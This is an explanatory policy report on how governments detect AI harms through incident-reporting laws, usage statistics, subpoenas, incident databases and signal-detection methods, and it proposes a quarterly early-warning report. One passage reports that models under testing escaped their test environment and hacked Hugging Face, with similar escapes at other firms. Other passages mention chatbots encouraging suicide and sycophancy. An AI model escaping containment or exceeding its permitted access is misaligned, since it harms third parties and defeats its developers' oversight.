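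### Conversations that no system can see

These methods all miss the use of models on private machines, unless the users choose to share their data. They also miss some of the companies' customers. Clio excludes trusted organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements, whose data Anthropic does not keep. Anthropic's published research also leaves out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API. Its safety staff examine part of the API traffic, but the pilot's data would give outside researchers no information about a scam run through an app built on Claude.

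The share of AI use hidden from providers may grow as companies offer more private services. Google has designed a cloud service called Private AI Compute so that a user's data is "not available to anyone other than the user". This protects people who write threats as well as people who ask medical questions. A provider that can't read requests can still test its model's capabilities and make it refuse harmful requests, but it will have to learn about successful misuse from the victims.

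## How warnings reach governments

Several laws now require AI companies to report to governments. Nearly all of them require incident reports, which describe a particular harm or dangerous event after it happens. A usage statistic counts what many people are doing with a tool, so it can rise while there are still few victims.

For example, a company might file an incident report when a user dies after a chatbot encouraged suicide. Usage statistics, such as the share of users who talked about suicide each month and how often the chatbot encouraged them, might have risen months before the death. The incident report is usually better evidence because somebody has confirmed that a person was harmed and has looked for the cause. The statistics are available sooner, but a rise in them has more possible explanations.

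### What companies must report

These are the main reporting duties in California, New York and the EU as of December 2026.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents |
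| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities or the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Serious incidents |
| California, SB 243 (from 1 July 2027) | Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year | Number of crisis referrals |

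Only SB 243 requires a regular count of something that happens in ordinary use.

SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of critical safety incident: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophe, a loss of control that leads to injury or major damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A California State Assembly analysis defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. AI-related losses in 2025 complaints to the FBI totaled $893 million, which would be below the $1 billion threshold even if a single scam had caused them all.

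A report to California can be very brief. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, as its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. These summaries contain the companies' own judgements of risk and need not include usage figures.

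In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the reporting threshold of that law, SB 53. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. It then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either. California's first yearly summary under the law could therefore omit all three companies' escapes.

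*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that its reporting form has the same four items. Faster reports give officials more time to respond, but they won't cover misuse that falls below the reporting threshold.

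The EU has separate duties for AI models and for the systems built on them. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

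For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company must report the incident once it has established that a causal link to the system is at least reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if someone died. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls this duty an "early warning system", and several reports together may indeed reveal a pattern before more people are hurt. But a gradual rise in dependence on a chatbot would produce no report until someone was seriously harmed, and the company could then dispute the cause.

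An amendment published in July 2026 also delayed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The reporting article has applied since August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until those rules apply. The same law requires companies to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use. This requirement is closer to usage monitoring, but companies don't have to send the data to anyone routinely, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

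### A yearly count of crisis referrals

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, operators must report how many referrals they made in the preceding calendar year, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22603*. The Office of Suicide Prevention must then post data from the reports on its website, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

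The first reports will cover 2026. The state would find out about a jump in referrals 18 months later if it happened in January 2026, and six months later if it happened at the end of December. A yearly total also hides short episodes. Suppose an update doubled the rate of referrals and the company withdrew it after four days, about as long as ChatGPT's most sycophantic version was available. The year's total would rise by only $4/365$, or about 1.1%.

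A larger change would still be hard to interpret. The number of referrals is

$$C=N\,p\,s\,r$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $p$ the share who express suicidal thoughts, $s$ the share of those whom the software detects, and $r$ the average number of referrals for each person detected. If users increase from 1 million to 1.5 million and detection improves from 60% to 80%, referrals double even though $p$ has not changed. A low count could mean that few users are suicidal or that the chatbot fails to notice them, so an operator that improves its safeguards may look worse than one that neglects them.

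The count could still be useful if the operator published its number of users and described any changes to its software. A tenfold difference in referrals per user between two similar apps would give the state good reason to ask questions. An earlier version of the bill would have provided more information. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to submit to regular independent audits. The second count would have measured the behaviour that Replika users described, which a company could have corrected.

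### Demands for records

Governments can also demand records that no law requires companies to report. In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their companion chatbots. It asked how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law, so it could in principle ask for usage data before a harm becomes common.

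Such studies can be slow. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video-streaming companies to hand over information, and it published its staff's report in September 2024. Megan Garcia had sued over her son's death almost a year before the FTC issued the chatbot orders.

In 2026, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). States have similar powers. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company in November over the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’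 AI agent hack*, 2026).

A subpoena can obtain evidence that no routine report contains, such as A/B test results. But investigators need to suspect something before they send one, and the answers often stay confidential until a settlement or trial. Companies also record different things in different ways, so one-off demands don't produce figures that a government can track from month to month.

### Incident databases

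Anyone can consult the databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and its editors group them by event. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and group news articles. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity, so it has the same gaps as that database.

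These collections are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start with public sources, which are cheap to monitor. Trends in the collections are much less reliable, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how much journalists report as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose 1,000 people a month suffer some harm and newspapers report 2% of the cases, so a database gains 20 entries a month. After a famous lawsuit, newspapers report 6%, and monthly entries triple to 60 although the harm has not changed. Later the harm doubles to 2,000 cases a month, but editors have lost interest and newspapers report only 1%, so monthly entries fall back to 20.

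Coverage also varies by type of harm. For example, a girl whose classmates have made a nude picture of her may tell nobody. News reports can affect official figures too, because the EU's code of practice asks companies to look for serious incidents in the media and incident databases.

### Linking usage to harm

Stein and colleagues want governments to connect usage data with data on incidents. They list figures a government could request: the size of a product's user base, use by industry and region, the purposes of requests, how often a model uses tools such as a web browser, and how many requests are refused and accounts closed. For instance, if a few AI systems screened job applicants for many employers, a bias in one could affect people across an industry. Usage data would show which systems to check, and complaints from applicants would help show whether harm had occurred.

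Stein and colleagues base their proposal partly on Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can also compel businesses to answer its surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker to set up, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Stein and colleagues recommend starting with a few figures, checking whether they are useful, and then revising the request.

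Nicholas argued for giving researchers access to usage data in a paper published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group. Outside researchers can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, and can check its classifications. EU law already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. But such access is slow, as Anthropic's pilot showed, so a government would still need regular usage figures.

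Drug regulators have long experience of combining weak reports. Doctors and patients send in suspected side effects, and software looks for a drug that appears unusually often with one of them. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. Imagine that a government hotline collected complaints about chatbots in the same way:

| | Mentions delusions | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
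| Chatbot A | 24 | 376 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 192 | 9,408 | 9,600 |

The ratio compares the share of complaints that mention delusions:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{24/400}{192/9{,}600}=\frac{6\%}{2\%}=3$$

If delusions were equally common in complaints about every chatbot, about nine of Chatbot A's 400 complaints would mention them. A common rule in drug safety treats a combination as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Here it is about 29, so the hotline should investigate.

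The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how many people use each chatbot, but this is also its main weakness. If Chatbot A has 20 million users and the others have 80 million, Chatbot A receives 1.2 complaints about delusions per million users, half the others' rate of 2.4. Its high ratio could mean only that its users rarely complain about anything else. The PRR would also miss a problem common to all chatbots. If complaints about delusions tripled for every product, the ratio would fall only slightly, from 3 to 2.8.

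Publicity can also inflate the ratio. If 16 of the 24 complaints came from people who had just read about a lawsuit against Chatbot A, removing them would leave 8 out of 384, and the ratio would fall to about 1.04. Drug regulators therefore treat a signal as a reason to examine cases and usage more closely. Stein and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with monitoring of the whole population, and can then change a warning label or, in extreme cases, withdraw a drug. An AI hotline would need access to usage data and some power to act on its findings.

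### Companies' objections

Companies can reasonably object that users expect their conversations to be private. This is a strong argument against sending chat logs to a government, which might use them to find its critics. It is a much weaker argument against sharing quarterly totals for large groups, particularly if the company adds noise and sets a minimum group size.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold some figures than others. A breakdown of use by industry could show competitors which markets to enter, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The number of users who show signs of suicidal intent has little such commercial value. A regulator could keep sensitive breakdowns confidential, but full secrecy has risks. Stein and colleagues cite other industries in which confidential monitoring created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

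Companies also fear helping attackers. A detailed account of a successful method might teach it to others, and a sudden fall in banned accounts might show criminals that a new method works. Publishing only broad categories, a few weeks late, would reduce both risks, and security agencies could still receive the details immediately. Companies already describe criminals' methods in their threat reports, so they evidently think some disclosure does more good than harm.

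Legal exposure is probably the hardest objection to answer. A company that counts users in crisis creates evidence that it knew about them, and plaintiffs will ask why it didn't do more. When OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, news outlets ran headlines that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide, while a competitor that had never counted got no such coverage. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says the Commission's template for incident reports makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that alone doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the reported facts.

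A law could give companies limited protection for the act of reporting while leaving them liable for what they did or failed to do. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can be spared a penalty. Mandatory reporting would also mean that the first company to publish was not the only one. Under either measure, companies would still have an incentive to detect less misuse, which Stein and colleagues list as a drawback of misuse statistics, so someone outside each company has to check how well it looks for misuse.

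### A minimal early-warning report

A useful report could be short. It might cover half a dozen harms, such as signs of suicidal intent, signs of delusion, requests for sexual images of real people, scams and attempts to break into computers. For each of them it would need five things:

1. The same definition from one quarter to the next, with examples of what counts. If the definition has to change, the company gives figures under both versions for a year.
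2. Denominators: the number of active users and conversations, the number the company examined, and which products it left out. The report counts affected people separately from conversations, so that one user who returns every night doesn't look like a hundred.
3. A log of changes to detection, including new classifiers, different thresholds and extra reviewers.
4. Publication every quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end.
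5. An outside audit by people whom the company does not choose, and who can read a sample of conversations under strict confidentiality.

The log of changes would have made the false positives in Amazon's child abuse reports much easier to recognise. It also lets a company correct its figures. Suppose a company introduces a new classifier between spring and summer, and the cases it finds rise from 500 to 900 per million users. If the new classifier finds 1.5 times as many cases as the old one in the same sample of summer conversations, the old one would have found about 600 per million in summer. The underlying rise is therefore about 20%, not 80%.

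The auditors would check a random sample of flagged conversations to estimate the classifier's precision. Finding missed cases is harder. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is a missed case, auditors would have to read 100,000 to expect to find one. They could instead read more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged, along with a smaller random sample of the rest, and weight the results to correct for the different sampling rates.

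With this timetable, a change would become public one to four months after it began, if it was large enough to show in that quarter's figures. Under SB 243, it takes six to 18 months. A fixed list of harms would miss new kinds of misuse, so the report should also briefly describe any new methods investigators had found. For cyberattacks, descriptions like these gave earlier warning than the statistics on banned accounts. The report would not cover open models on private computers, so governments would still need surveys, complaints and capability tests for those.

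Quarterly figures would be too slow for an episode like Grok's, in which millions of images appeared within nine days. A law could also require a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours if the rate of any listed harm doubled from one week to the next. This rule would need a minimum, perhaps 100 confirmed cases, because a rise from three cases to six is usually due to chance.
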